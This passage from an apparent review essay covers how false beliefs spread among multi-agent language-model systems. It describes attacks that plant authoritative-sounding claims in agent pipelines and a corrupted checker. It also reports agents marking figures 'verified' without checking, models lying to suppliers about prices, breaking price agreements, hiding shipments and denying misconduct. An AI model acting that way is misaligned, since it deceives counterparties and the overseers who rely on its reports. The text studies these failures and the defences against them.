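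When the speakers had roles, the agent made the most mistakes with six of them, and with nine or more it made fewer than it had made alone. Xu and colleagues think that a large, well-coordinated group looks like a conspiracy and makes the agent suspicious. They may be right, but the script also changed as the group grew. The ninth, tenth and eleventh speakers simply agreed after the doubter had already been persuaded. The agent might have found that odd in a group of any size.

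### What the agent writes in its notes

Most studies of peer pressure end when the discussion ends. Xu and colleagues added a step that resembles the Village's memory system. After the discussion, the agent wrote a short summary of what it remembered and how it had reasoned. It then answered the question again in a new session, where it could see the summary but not the discussion.

In groups without roles, the median shift rate across the 13 models fell from 53% straight after the discussion to 40% when the agents answered from their notes. GPT-5's rate fell from 27.4% to 3.0%, and its error rate from notes was lower than when it had answered alone. Writing the notes may have given it a chance to reconsider. Llama 3.1-8B's shift rate rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. Writing notes can therefore help correct the mistake or reinforce it, depending on the model.

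The published figures contradict one another, so it is unclear whether the more persuasive group with roles has a lasting effect. GPT-5 got 17.6% of questions wrong when answering alone and, according to its shift rate, later lost only 1.67% of its right answers to that group. Its error rate from notes could therefore have been at most 19%, but the paper reports 39.3%. The figures for nine other models in this condition are also inconsistent, though by smaller margins.

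In a further test with medical questions, a model said correctly that people with a rare disease that turns muscle into bone usually die of lung disease. Five speakers without roles argued for septicemia, and the model switched. In its note it wrote, "I recall learning about myositis ossificans progressive during my studies in pathology," though it had never studied pathology. It also mentioned that its colleagues agreed, but presented this as support for something it already knew. The instructions had asked for "relevant experience", which may have prompted the invention. Still, this note gave a false source for the claim, whereas the Village's notes about the contact list had only left the source out.

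### Teaching an agent to resist

Xu and colleagues tried two sets of instructions as a remedy. The first told the agent to settle on its own answer first, treat the others' statements as unchecked claims, and change its mind only for a much better argument. The second told it to analyse the conversation for signs of coordinated persuasion. When GPT-4o faced the group with roles, the first set cut the shift rate from 56.0% to 17.0%, and the second cut it to 25.2%. When the agent answered from its notes, the rate was near 15% with either set.

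The first instruction helps only when the agent already knows the answer, such as that humans have no tails. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no knowledge of its own about what Heifer had written to Sonnet 4.5, so consulting itself first would not have helped, and someone had to open the email to find out.

They also retrained a small model, Llama 3.1-8B. When trained only on examples of resisting a group, it lost 18.2% of its right answers to the misleading speakers instead of 99.5%. But it also lost 38.5% of them when the group argued for the right answer, because it had learned to reject whatever the group said. Adding examples in which the group's help was useful brought the losses to 21.5% with misleading groups and 1.1% with correct ones. In the Village, the people trying to correct the agents used the same chat as everyone else, so an agent trained only to resist might have resisted Binksmith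 too.

### Who reads whom

A discussion in which everyone hears everyone is only one way to connect agents. In many groups, each agent passes its work to the next, or a coordinator hands out tasks and collects the results. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim moves through such a network, borrowing from models of epidemics. In each round, an agent's chance *p* of holding the claim changes as follows:

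*p*(next) = (1 − δ) *p* + (1 − *p*) [ 1 − (1 − β*p*₁)(1 − β*p*₂)… ]

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances that the agents whose messages the agent reads believe the claim. β is the chance that reading one believer's message converts the agent, and δ is the chance that it later drops the claim. The product in brackets is the chance that none of the agents it reads converts it.

For five agents that all read one another, the best-fitting β was 0.37, meaning that an agent that reads one believer has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round. With two believers the chance is 60%, and with four it is 84%. The formula treats each believer's influence as independent, even if all four got the claim from the same source.

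From this, Xie and colleagues derive a rule that a small error will grow if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ depends on who reads whom. The value of ρ is 4 for five agents that all read one another, 2 for a coordinator with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, so the rule predicts that an error in a chain can never grow. Yet in their own trials the planted text reached 92% of the agents in the chain. Agents in these trials almost never dropped the text (δ was close to zero), so it could move along the chain one agent at a time without multiplying. The rule is therefore a poor guide for chains, a common way of connecting agents.

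The formula fitted the trials closely, but it had two adjustable numbers and only four points to match in each network. The trials were also small, with five agents and five rounds each. The planted "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the codeword exactly. The trials therefore measured how easily agents copy text, which is a condition for spreading a false belief, rather than the spread of belief itself.

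### How the claim enters

Two other tests used claims with meaning. Xie and colleagues built groups of three or four agents with six popular software frameworks and planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six groups, every agent ended up using the notice, and in the sixth, 89% did. The notice spread even in groups that included a reviewer. It moved one agent at a time in a chain, but reached everyone before the third message in groups with a shared conversation. The AI Village is closer to the groups with a shared conversation, since all its agents read one chat.

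However, these agents had a good reason to use the notice, because it was in the first agent's instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. The result shows how reliably an instruction spreads, which is less surprising than another agent's mistake spreading as far would be.

In the other test, the researchers planted the claim in an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it affected the finished work in at most 11.7% of tasks, except in one framework on one type of task, where the figure was 46.7%. When the researchers made the same claim sound authoritative or urgent, it affected the finished work in 77% to 100% of tasks in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

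The figures for plain claims are lower than the 37% of right answers that a single speaker overturned in the Mandela experiments, but Xie and colleagues set a harder test. Their claim had to survive several agents' work and end up in the final product, whereas the listening agent in the Mandela experiments had to pick an answer immediately after hearing a case for the wrong one.

The framing result may also help explain why some claims took hold in the Village and others did not. o3's contact list came with a task for a colleague, and GLM-5.2 posted its warning about the loan as a "security flag". Neither agent was trying to manipulate anyone, but both messages carried more weight than a bare statement would have.

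The spread also depended on which agent received the claim first. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the workers, planting it with the coordinator affected the whole group every time. Planting it with a worker led to infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%, because the workers hear from one another mainly through the coordinator.

Xie and colleagues then tested a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and holds back any that conflict. The setting that used the least text kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents just reviewed their own output. The strictest setting reached 94% but used more than four times as much text as self-review. When the filter still checked claims but no longer held messages back, the success rate fell to 3.1%. Blocking the claim early also helped,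 because later corrections had more work to undo.

### Rings, hubs and a corrupted checker

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* compares three networks. Six agents, built from three recent models, answered 1,317 quiz questions over five rounds while reading their neighbours' answers. The author broke each answer into separate statements, counted the false ones, and divided the number in the last round by the number in the first. A ratio above 1 means errors increased.

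With false claims planted in the group, errors grew least when each agent read only its neighbours in a ring (1.18), more when every agent read every other (1.37), and most when a few agents had most of the connections (1.45). This agrees with the coordinator results, although six agents are very few for testing that last kind of network.

The type of attack affected the growth of errors as much as the network did. Errors grew by a factor of 1.28 with one compromised agent but only 1.12 with two that told the same false story, perhaps because the single agent had planted more claims. The largest growth, 1.45, came from corrupting the component that checked the agents' statements. The agents then took on more false claims in the second round than in the first, whereas in the other two attacks they took on fewer. A group that relies on a checker has no obvious way to find out that the checker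 is wrong. Claudius had produced a harmless version of this problem when it ticked off claims that nobody had checked.

When nobody planted anything, errors shrank slightly, to 0.94 of their starting level. Even with false claims planted and no defence in place, the group made slightly fewer false statements than a single agent (11.8% against 13.1%). Differences this small deserve little weight, because the paper's tables disagree. For the undisturbed group, the rate of false statements is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another, and errors shrank in one table but stayed level in another. The differences between networks are larger and probably more reliable, but they come from one author's work, which nobody seems to have repeated.

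### True fragments, false story

In all the experiments so far, somebody states the false claim. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would reach an unsupported conclusion by itself if it saw only true statements, selected and ordered to suggest that conclusion. They used 1,090 rumours from six news events, such as the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney.

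An agent first read a feed of posts about an event and reported what it thought had happened, with a confidence score. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, there were at least half of all runs in which the agent accepted the rumour after earlier reporting a confidence of 0.8 or higher.

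One feed placed a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts established. Another feed mentioned 13 people, and most agents took this as the number of hostages.

Accepting an unsupported claim was not always a mistake. One feed reported that a plane had disappeared from radar and gave the time 9:39, and the agents concluded, as most readers would have, that it had disappeared at 9:39. The unsupported claims were also not necessarily false, because the dataset's label "rumour" doesn't settle whether a claim is true.

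The researchers then tried two ways of catching the errors. In the first, five separate runs of the same model voted on each rumour. In the second, another model acted as judge after reading the original feed and all five reports. The acceptance rate stayed between 59.6% and 75.0% after the vote and between 57.7% and 69.5% after the judge's review. The judge sometimes overruled the majority. In one case, four of the five analysts believed that a gunman in Ottawa was a convert to Islam, but the judge rejected the claim.

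The five analysts agreed because they were the same model reading the same feed. They never exchanged a message, so this is not evidence that agents persuade one another. The result is more relevant to Project Vend, where the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, than to the contact list.

This experiment comes closest to how the Heifer claim began, when Sonnet 4.5 misread a genuine refusal as containing a review of the tool. It also resembles the loan case, where GLM-5.2 itself made the link between a real break-in and real repayment requests. Nobody had arranged the facts to mislead the agent in either case. An agent may not need a skilled deceiver to form a false belief, although a deceiver helps. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure for building feeds led to 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt.

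Hu and colleagues also built a checker that tests whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Giving the agents its results improved their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The same test would have exposed the Heifer story, since no email said that Heifer had reviewed anything. But the checker found no such post in 61% of the feeds about claims that were not rumours, so an agent that followed it closely would also doubt many ordinary conclusions that need two pieces of evidence.

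### How far the tests resemble the episodes

These experiments measure belief in different ways. Xu and colleagues use an agent's choice among options, and Hu and colleagues use its verdict on a rumour. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* counts false statements and also records confidence, which was a weak guide to accuracy. GPT-5.3 was about 90% confident on average but right 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues come closest to measuring action, because their main tests counted a claim when an agent's work relied on it. No agent in these experiments lost money over a false claim or complained to a stranger about it.

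Only Xu and colleagues asked again after removing the group. The other studies measured belief while the planted material was still in front of the agents. The simulation by Yu and colleagues described earlier offers a different kind of evidence about whether false beliefs persist, since its agents still accepted more than a quarter of the false claims after every agent had received a correction.

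Most of the tests also last five rounds or fewer, whereas the search for the contact list went on for four days. A five-round test can't show what happens after an agent has shortened its notes several times, or after the group has built up a folder of documents that mention the claim.

Most of the questions come from quizzes, which could bias the results in either direction. A model has often learned the answer to a quiz question in training, so it has a reason to doubt colleagues who give a false one. An agent that hears about a colleague's phone call or email has no such knowledge, and may accept a false claim more easily than the agents in these experiments did. On the other hand, the agents in the Mandela experiments couldn't look anything up, which may have made them easier to mislead, while Opus 4.5 could have checked its own messages.

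Finally, the experimenter supplies the claim and often the colleagues too, so these experiments can measure how a false belief spreads but not how often agents would produce one on their own. Scripted colleagues also never change their minds, whereas o3 did about the leadership vote once Sonnet had opened the responses. When *Collective Hallucination* let six agents answer with nothing planted, their errors did not grow, and most plainly worded claims in the tests by Xie and colleagues did not spread. Many errors in real groups probably die out too, and nobody writes about them. The errors that lasted in the Village had something sustaining them, such as an empty file with the right name, a pitch that needed a satisfied partner, or a real theft on the same afternoon.

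## Experiments that follow an error down a chain of agents

The experiments with planted claims mostly measured whether an agent accepts what other agents tell it. In a chain, the agent also rewrites the claim and passes it on, so the error can shrink, grow or change form. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree, since one found that errors fade as they pass from agent to agent and the other found that they become harder to catch.

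### Fewer errors at the end

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent in a chain answers a prompt, and each later agent sees the prompt and all the earlier answers before it writes its own.

The scoring works claim by claim. A language model splits each answer into single factual statements, and each statement gets two scores. The first comes from a list of verified facts about the topic:

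*r* = [ (1 − *s*) + λψ ] ÷ (1 + λ)

Here *s* is the claim's similarity to the closest fact on the list, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of fabrication, such as invented names, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. For the second score, a language model judges whether the claim is correct, an unsupported inference, a fabrication, a contradiction or inconsistent with its context. The researchers average each score over all the claims in the answer and combine the two averages:

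*H* = *w* × (average from the list) + (1 − *w*) × (average from the judge)

The weight *w* is larger when the list covers the answer well. *H* runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), but an *H* of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of the claims are false, because a true claim can score badly if the list contains nothing like it.

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, which the paper measures separately as agreement with the verified facts, also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

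The drop in score combines the effect of being third in the chain with the effect of using a different model. Judging by each model's average score, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the three-agent chains and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last. LLaMA's average over all its answers is 0.272413, which matches the last agent's score to six decimal places. The paper gives no score for LLaMA answering alone.

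A separate test of all six possible orders helps to distinguish the effect of the chain from that of the last model. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. It had scored about 0.42 as the first agent, so it did better by roughly 0.09 when it had two earlier answers to work from. When LLaMA wrote last, the score was 0.263 or 0.271. About three fifths of the original drop thus seems to come from the chain and the rest from the choice of the last model, although the paper doesn't report how many runs the order test used.

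Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim to its closest counterpart in the next answer. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. They left the error intact in 21.3% and made 7.3% worse. They deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they "overcorrected", distorting a true claim or removing it without need. Deleting and overcorrecting probably explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

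An average over claims can also improve when no error has been corrected. Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them false. If the next agent adds ten true statements, the false share drops from 20% to 10% with both errors still in place. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. It also announces experiments with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but gives no results for either.

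### Harder to see

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a chain in which each agent has a different job. A Researcher takes figures from a company's financial filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later agent sees only the text written by the agent before it, so only the Researcher can see the filings.

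The experimenters changed 346 numbers in the Researcher's output across 140 questions, moving dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's example, the Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer praises the reasoning as sound.

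Two checkers read the output of every agent. One was gpt-4o, which had no source documents and judged whether a figure looked plausible. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the Researcher, 60.4% after the Analyst, 53.2% after the Writer and 50.9% after the Reviewer. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. At least one of the two flagged 97.7% of the errors at the start and 76.3% at the end. Detection fell most at the first handover, where a figure became the input to a calculation. The Reviewer, whose job was to find mistakes, had almost no effect.

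A better judge catches more errors but still misses some. Of the models tested on the Researcher's text, Qwen3.5-397B did best, catching 87.0% of the errors. Those it missed were mainly in dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be wrong by 15% and still look ordinary.

Singh and Pawar describe the error as going through four states. To measure how easily it passes from one to the next, they ran the chain again with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and placed a program they call a gate at each of the three handovers. Each gate compared figures with reference values and attached a correction for the next agent. The probability of escape is the share of the 346 errors that a gate failed to flag.

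| State of the error | Boeing example | Escapes the next gate, as published | Escapes, counting only numbers still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | Costs were $71.2 billion | 24.6% | 22% |
| Derived | Costs rose 8.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Narrative | Supply chain trouble pushed costs up | 89.3% | 57% |
| Invisible | The Reviewer approves the report | no gate | no gate |

The last column is a recalculation, because the published figures overstate how steeply the risk rises. The second and third gates read text from which agents had already removed many errors, thanks to the first gate. Only 24.6% of the planted numbers remained when the Writer had finished. The third gate flagged 10.7% of all 346 planted numbers, which is about 43% of those it could have found. The recalculation assumes that the gates flagged only planted numbers still in the text. On that assumption, errors still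 become harder to catch, but most of the difficulty arises when they are turned into prose.

Singh and Pawar also multiply the three gates' escape rates to predict how many errors survive all the gates. The product is 10.6%, but 16.2% of the planted numbers reached the final report. They attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the gates failed to match. Another reason is that the gates mostly caught the same errors. The first gate flagged 75.4%, and all three together flagged only 76.9%. Independent gates with the same escape rates would have flagged 89.4%.

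### When to check

Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted numbers reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check after the Reviewer and 16.2% with gates at every handover. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the check after the Reviewer could flag an error but not correct it. The experiment did not test a final check that could send the report back.

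The experiment does show that flagging an error doesn't ensure that it gets corrected. The first gate flagged three quarters of the planted numbers, yet 70.2% of the planted numbers still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% when there was no gate. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the agents removed the wrong number without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) make the same distinction more generally. They describe a later agent as first deciding whether to treat what it receives as authoritative, then writing a reply given that decision, and the reply can be wrong even when the decision is right.

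The holes seem to make the reports read worse. Gated reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, against 4.44 for reports with only a final check. But at least part of that gap is noise, because reports with no check scored 4.16, and the final check could not have raised that score without changing the reports.

Singh and Pawar recommend checking before an agent writes anything to lasting memory, since every agent that reads the memory later will inherit any error in it. This advice applies to the AI Village better than their percentages do, because their gates had reference values to compare with and nobody in the Village had a list of correct facts.

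### How both studies can be right

Both studies found that the number of errors fell along the chain. In Singh and Pawar's chain without gates, the share of planted numbers still present fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 60.7% after the Reviewer, even though no agent was correcting errors. Agents leave things out when they summarise, including some of the errors.

An invented example shows how a draft with fewer errors can be more dangerous. Suppose a first draft contains ten errors, and a careful reader would spot eight and miss two. After three rewrites six errors remain, but they are now embedded in explanations, and the reader spots two and misses four.

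Singh and Pawar's data do not prove that the surviving errors were harder to find. Their detection rates count as missed every planted error that neither checker flagged, including errors that may have dropped out of the text. Counting only the planted numbers still in the text would overlook errors that remain in figures based on them. If the Writer leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3%, the planted number is gone and the report is still wrong. The higher escape rate at the third gate, even after the recalculation, is the best evidence that the surviving errors were harder to find.

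Scoring each claim separately might also miss some of these surviving errors. Jamshidi and colleagues count a claim as weakened when its score improves, but a claim can come closer to a verified fact by becoming vaguer. For example, "Costs rose because of supply problems" is hard to mark as false, whatever the costs were.

The difference between the tasks should also affect the result. A later agent can use its training to correct a colleague's mistake about photosynthesis, as it can with quiz questions. But no agent knows Boeing's costs for a given year well enough to notice that a figure is 15% off, and the agents in Singh and Pawar's chain could not look them up. The false beliefs in the Village were more like the Boeing figure, but they did not always become vaguer. The Heifer claim grew into a claim of a global rollout, which is much easier to disprove than a kind word.

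*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) had already used the image of a snowball for a single model that makes a false claim and then supports it with more false claims, some of which it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

### The metrics file labelled "verified"

An error can also stay the same but go unnoticed because the label attached to it becomes more reassuring. Failure-First, a small AI safety research project, described a case from its own work. Its agents shared a file of official figures about the project's tests, and a line at the top gave the date the figures were last verified. According to the file, a language model had graded 17,311 test results and 220 were still waiting to be graded. The human operator queried the database and found 10,944 graded results and 6,342 ungraded ones.

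Over several sessions, agents had updated the date and marked the figures as verified without querying the database. In at least one case, an agent "verified" a number by comparing the metrics file with a second shared file that had been copied from it, so the two were bound to agree. The "verified" labels appeared beside a precise figure in a file meant for reference, unlike Claudius's ticks in Project Vend, which appeared beside obvious hyperbole.

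The project could not identify the session that introduced the original mistake, so its cause is unknown. The file's two figures add up to 17,531 and the database's to 17,286, so the agents had the number of results nearly right but the split badly wrong. Perhaps an early session counted something other than grades from a language model, though the account doesn't say so.

Failure-First attributes the error to the workflow. The agents' instructions favoured finishing tasks quickly, and an agent that queried the database again would have seemed to be repeating work. The project proposes a script that compares the file with the database before anyone changes the date, and a rule that agents must write whether they queried the database or only read the file. The rule would record where a claim came from and add a few words.

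This is a single case, reported without logs by the project it happened to, which also sells services based on its research. It is still useful to compare with the experiments, because the number never turned into a calculation or a story. Anyone with access to the database could have shown it was false at any time with one query.

### Corrections that arrive late

The operator fixed the metrics file in one step by editing it. Agents that are still talking to one another are harder to correct, and a correction may reach them after they have moved on. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) uses control theory to study the effects of this delay.

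In the simplest case there is one belief, and *x* is its distance from the truth. It can be positive or negative, like an estimate of a price that is too high or too low. In each round a verifier, meaning an agent or program that checks the belief, pushes it back towards the truth:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *g* is the strength of the correction and *d* is its delay in rounds. With no delay and *g* = 1, the belief becomes correct in one step. With a delay, the verifier reacts to the error as it was *d* rounds ago, so it keeps adjusting the belief after the belief is correct.

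Take a correction with strength 0.8 and a belief that starts 10 too high and has been there for some time:

| Round | No delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |
| 13 | 0.0 | 2.2 | −32.0 |

Without delay, the error vanishes. With a delay of one round, the belief overshoots, swings back and slowly settles. With a delay of two rounds, each swing is larger than the last, so the same correction makes the belief worse.

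The belief settles only if *g* is positive and below a limit:

*g* < 2 · sin( π / (2(2*d* + 1)) )

The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.618 with a delay of two. Itkin proves the formula for delays of one round or more and gives the limit for immediate correction separately.

The limit is the strength at which the swings neither grow nor die out. At that strength the error follows a wave that turns by a fixed angle θ each round, written *x*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ with *z* = *e*^(*i*θ). Putting this into the equation gives *z*ᵈ(1 − *z*) = *g*. Since *g* is positive, the angle of the left side must be zero. The number 1 − *z* has length 2 sin(θ/2) and angle (θ − π)/2, so *d*θ + (θ − π)/2 = 0, and θ = π/(2*d* + 1). The length must equal *g*, which gives the formula. A full swing at the limit takes 2(2*d* + 1) rounds. With *d* = 1 and *g* = 1, for example, the error runs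 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats.

Itkin's full model has a network of agents that also pull one another towards their own views. If messages between agents take as long as corrections, the sum of the two pulls has to stay below the limit. The model assumes that the verifier is always right and that every agent responds to it in proportion to the error, but neither is guaranteed with real verifiers and agents.

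### What the tests of delay found

The first version appeared in June 2026 as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. It reported that experiments on five open models confirmed the predicted swings, and that the swings disappeared when agents answered factual questions and the verifier tied them to evidence. Itkin revised and retitled the paper in September, weakening the first claim and withdrawing the second.

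In the experiment behind the first claim, agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program outside the models had the right answers. It took the agent's error from an earlier round, subtracted half of it from the current estimate and suggested the result. The prompt told the agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and not to use their own knowledge. The revised paper covers six models. The limit is about 0.285 for a delay of five rounds. At that delay, the estimates overshot the truth in both directions in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the models and in 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo. Without delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs. Itkin also found that the original delays were mislabelled by one round, so runs marked 1 and 6 had delays of 0 and 5.

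The large swings were built into the program. Agents that follow its instructions will reproduce the arithmetic in the table above, and the models mostly did. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary verifier, which reads a claim and writes a comment, pushes with a fixed strength in this way.

In the revised paper, Itkin shows that the second claim holds only if nothing keeps pushing the agents towards falsehood. The claim rested on the plausible argument that a late correction cannot overshoot, because a factual answer cannot be better than correct. But with a steady push, such as a colleague that keeps repeating a wrong answer, the error can still rise and fall forever without dropping below zero.

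Itkin then ran a larger test with 400 new factual questions. Three agents discussed each question for 48 rounds with four peers that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier responded either to the agents' latest answers or to those from five rounds earlier. In the second half of the rounds, the share of wrong answers on the first set of questions was 11.8% without delay and 11.1% with it, and on the second set it was 7.8% in both conditions. The test was inconclusive on whether answers swung more under delay. Agents declined to answer about 27% of the time on the first set and 12% on the second, which counted as neither right nor wrong. The language model that graded the disputed answers had also seen the overall results beforehand.

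For the episodes in the Village, the more relevant danger is a correction that is too weak. The agents that searched for the contact list kept searching after several denials, which corresponds to a *g* close to zero in Itkin's equation. With *g* = 0, the error never changes, however promptly the correction arrives.

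## Simulated markets and games: promises broken, misread or never made

An agent that thinks another party has broken a promise may cut its prices, stop cooperating or complain to a third party, whether or not the belief is true. The accusation may rest on a promise that was broken, one that the agent misread or one that was never made.

| Did anyone promise? | Did they keep the promise? | Does the accuser believe in it? | What the accusation is | Example |
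|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Real betrayal | A shopkeeper undercuts a price floor that it proposed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | False alarm | Claude 3.5 Haiku threatens a supplier that has already delivered |
| One side thinks so | Not as that side understood it | Yes | Misread promise | One model takes an announced move as binding and the other does not |
| No | – | Yes | Phantom deal | The office agent complains about a paper price that nobody promised |
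| No | – | No | Bluff | An agent cites agreed terms that it knows it made up |

All five can produce the same message, "you broke our agreement". The false alarm, the phantom deal and the bluff are misattributed betrayals as this report defines them. A misread promise is harder to classify, because the log does contain the words that one side took as a promise. The table leaves out the case where an agent has dropped a promise from its notes and so won't complain when the other side breaks it.

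### A price floor in a simulated market

Vending-Bench Arena is a version of the simulated vending business in which several agents run machines at the same location. In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they emailed one another under human pseudonyms and knew the others were AIs, but not which models. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

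Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle to buy for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14 to attract their customers. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14, and Sol asked the management to intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it.

Sol's price cut was a real betrayal. Its complaint that Opus had sold below the floor was accurate but omitted that Sol had done so first. Only a day or so had passed, so Sol could probably still see its own price cut and was using the complaint as a tactic. An agent whose notes recorded only that Opus broke the floor would have sent the same complaint in good faith.

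Vending Times and Inc. Russia both report that Opus broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol two and Kimi one. Inc. Russia adds that Opus agreed to minimum prices while planning to undercut them on its most profitable products, so it did not simply forget these agreements. The totals are weaker evidence of which model is least trustworthy. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, so it may have had more agreements to break than the others. The agreements were also cartels, which cost customers money, so keeping them would not have been better behavior.

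The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists an average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in solo runs, where it had no rivals to betray. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the same figure as a record from "competitive" operation and attributes it partly to breaking agreements with rivals. Because the runs were solo, the figure is not evidence that breaking promises increased Opus's profits.

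Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model, behaved differently in four Arena games in September against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. It considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers also cautioned that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the test provides only individual observations, too few to rank the models' trustworthiness with confidence.

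### Lies and misremembered prices

Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This is close to the test of deception suggested earlier.

Opus 5.5 clearly failed the test. In one run it was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and the first supplier had refused. The competitor matched the invented price. In another run, Opus sent a new supplier a long list of prices that it said a previous distributor had charged. Every price was between 78% and 80% of the real one. An agent that misremembered would have overstated some prices and understated others, and Opus's reasoning confirms that it calculated the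 list.

In this case only the listener held the false belief. The competing supplier acted on a price nobody had ever charged, while Opus knew the real price. Andon Labs also reports that Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, which the table lists as a bluff.

The rule is hard to apply when the agent may no longer have the truth in its context window. In an earlier Arena test, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. If its notes no longer mentioned the episode, the denial could have been sincere, though a competitor with a record of the episode would have taken the denial for a second deception.

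An agent's notes can also preserve an intention to deceive. Grok 4.7 recorded as a policy that it should hide duplicate shipments, so it could keep doing so in later sessions without reconsidering. Deception was not necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra earned more in solo runs than any other model and never lied, according to Andon Labs.

### Announcements that only some models take as binding

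A full betrayal requires two parties who agree on what counts as a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that language models often disagree about this. Three recent models played six games of ten rounds, some in groups made up of one model and some in mixed groups. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then moved. Agents were free to make a different move from the one they had announced.

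When agents departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures were already in the private plan. The share was at least 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick in Diners and El Farol. In Diners, a group splits a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish. In El Farol, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In these tests, the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from nearly all its announcements in another, so an agent that has learned to trust a partner in one setting has little basis for trusting it in the next.

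In the mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, the game theorists' term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. This mismatch led to payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. The gaps appeared in the opening round and were still there after ten, so the models did not learn to interpret one another by playing together. The gaps also did not narrow when the model in the minority spoke last. That model presumably already knew what the others had announced, so the trouble probably lies in how it interprets the announcements.

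A model that treats announcements as binding will see a model that departs from its announcement as a cheat. The second model can truthfully answer that it never promised anything. Rereading the log can't settle the dispute, because both models agree on what was said but disagree on whether it was a promise.

Shi and colleagues conclude that operators should test the mix of models they plan to deploy. Another precaution would be to give agents a separate action for making a commitment, much as people sign contracts, and to tell them that nothing else counts as one. Phantom deals would then be easier to catch, because an agent that remembers an agreement could look for the signed commitment. This precaution would not have helped with the price floor, since Sol understood what it had agreed to.

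### More false statements among allies

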